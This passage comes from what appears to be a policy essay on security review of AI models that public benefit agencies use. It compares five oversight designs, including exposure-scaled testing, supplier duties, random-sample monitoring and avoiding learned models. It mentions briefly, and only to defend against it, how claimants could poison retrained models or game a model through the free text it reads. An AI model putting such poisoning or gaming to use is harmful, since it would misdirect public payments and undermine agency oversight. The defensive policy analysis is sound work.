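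Civil-society groups tend to focus first on errors, unfairness and the right to challenge a decision. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that without safeguards such as testing, monitoring and appeals, some of the riskiest federal tools would have no real oversight. The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* argues that faulty or biased systems can erode public trust in agencies. Neither focuses mainly on deliberate attacks. An agency with a limited budget could reasonably prioritize a working appeals process, since ordinary errors are already hurting claimants and attacks on benefit models remain mostly hypothetical.

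### Five designs

These positions suggest five ways to organise the duty, which an agency could combine.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal gate | No benefit model escapes testing | Testers spend time on systems that few people could attack |
| Gate scaled to exposure | Testers concentrate on systems that outsiders can influence | Agencies may understate the exposure |
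| Duties on suppliers | The supplier can inspect data and code that the agency never sees | The supplier cannot test claims that arrive after the sale |
| Continuous monitoring | Staff can notice poisoning through retraining, and new tricks | Money may be gone before anyone notices |
| No learned model | Nobody can poison training data that does not exist | People can still game a fixed rule |

A review requirement scaled to each system fits the break-even figures best, but the scale has to reflect security risk. Martin and colleagues rank nine uses of AI by their probable influence on the outcome of a claim. Interpreting and translating documents ranks near the bottom, and flagging suspected fraud ranks near the top. A system that reads documents may need more security attention than its rank suggests, because the claimant controls every word it reads.

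A system's exposure to attack depends on facts an auditor can check: whether the agency retrains the model on new claims, whether the model reads free text from claimants, and whether it can change a record or trigger a payment without an official. A system that meets any of these conditions could require the full review, and the others would get the short test. Agencies would find these facts harder to dispute than whether a model's output is a "principal basis" for a decision.

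RAND outlines four forms that duties on suppliers could take when the suppliers are developers of advanced AI: standards that the government enforces, government authorisation of developers for federal use, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with closer government cooperation. The first two would give a benefits agency more to rely on than a supplier's own assurance. None of the four would protect a model that the agency retrains on its own claims data.

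Monitoring covers that period. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of the AI's outputs, and consider this especially important for fraud detection. As with re-checking labels, a modest sample is likely to catch a trick that many claimants copy but miss one that hides a single provider. The agency also needs a pre-launch measurement to compare the results with, so monitoring works better after a review than in place of one.

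Sometimes an agency can do without a learned model. If it mainly wants to find undeclared savings, it can match claims against bank records, which requires no scoring rule. Selecting claims at random also gives an attacker nothing to adjust, though DWP rates its model as about three times as effective as random selection. Fixed scoring rules are a weaker alternative, since officials in Colombia manipulated one on a large scale once they had the formula. Comiter wants agencies to consider such alternatives while they are still planning a system, when choosing one could spare them the review.
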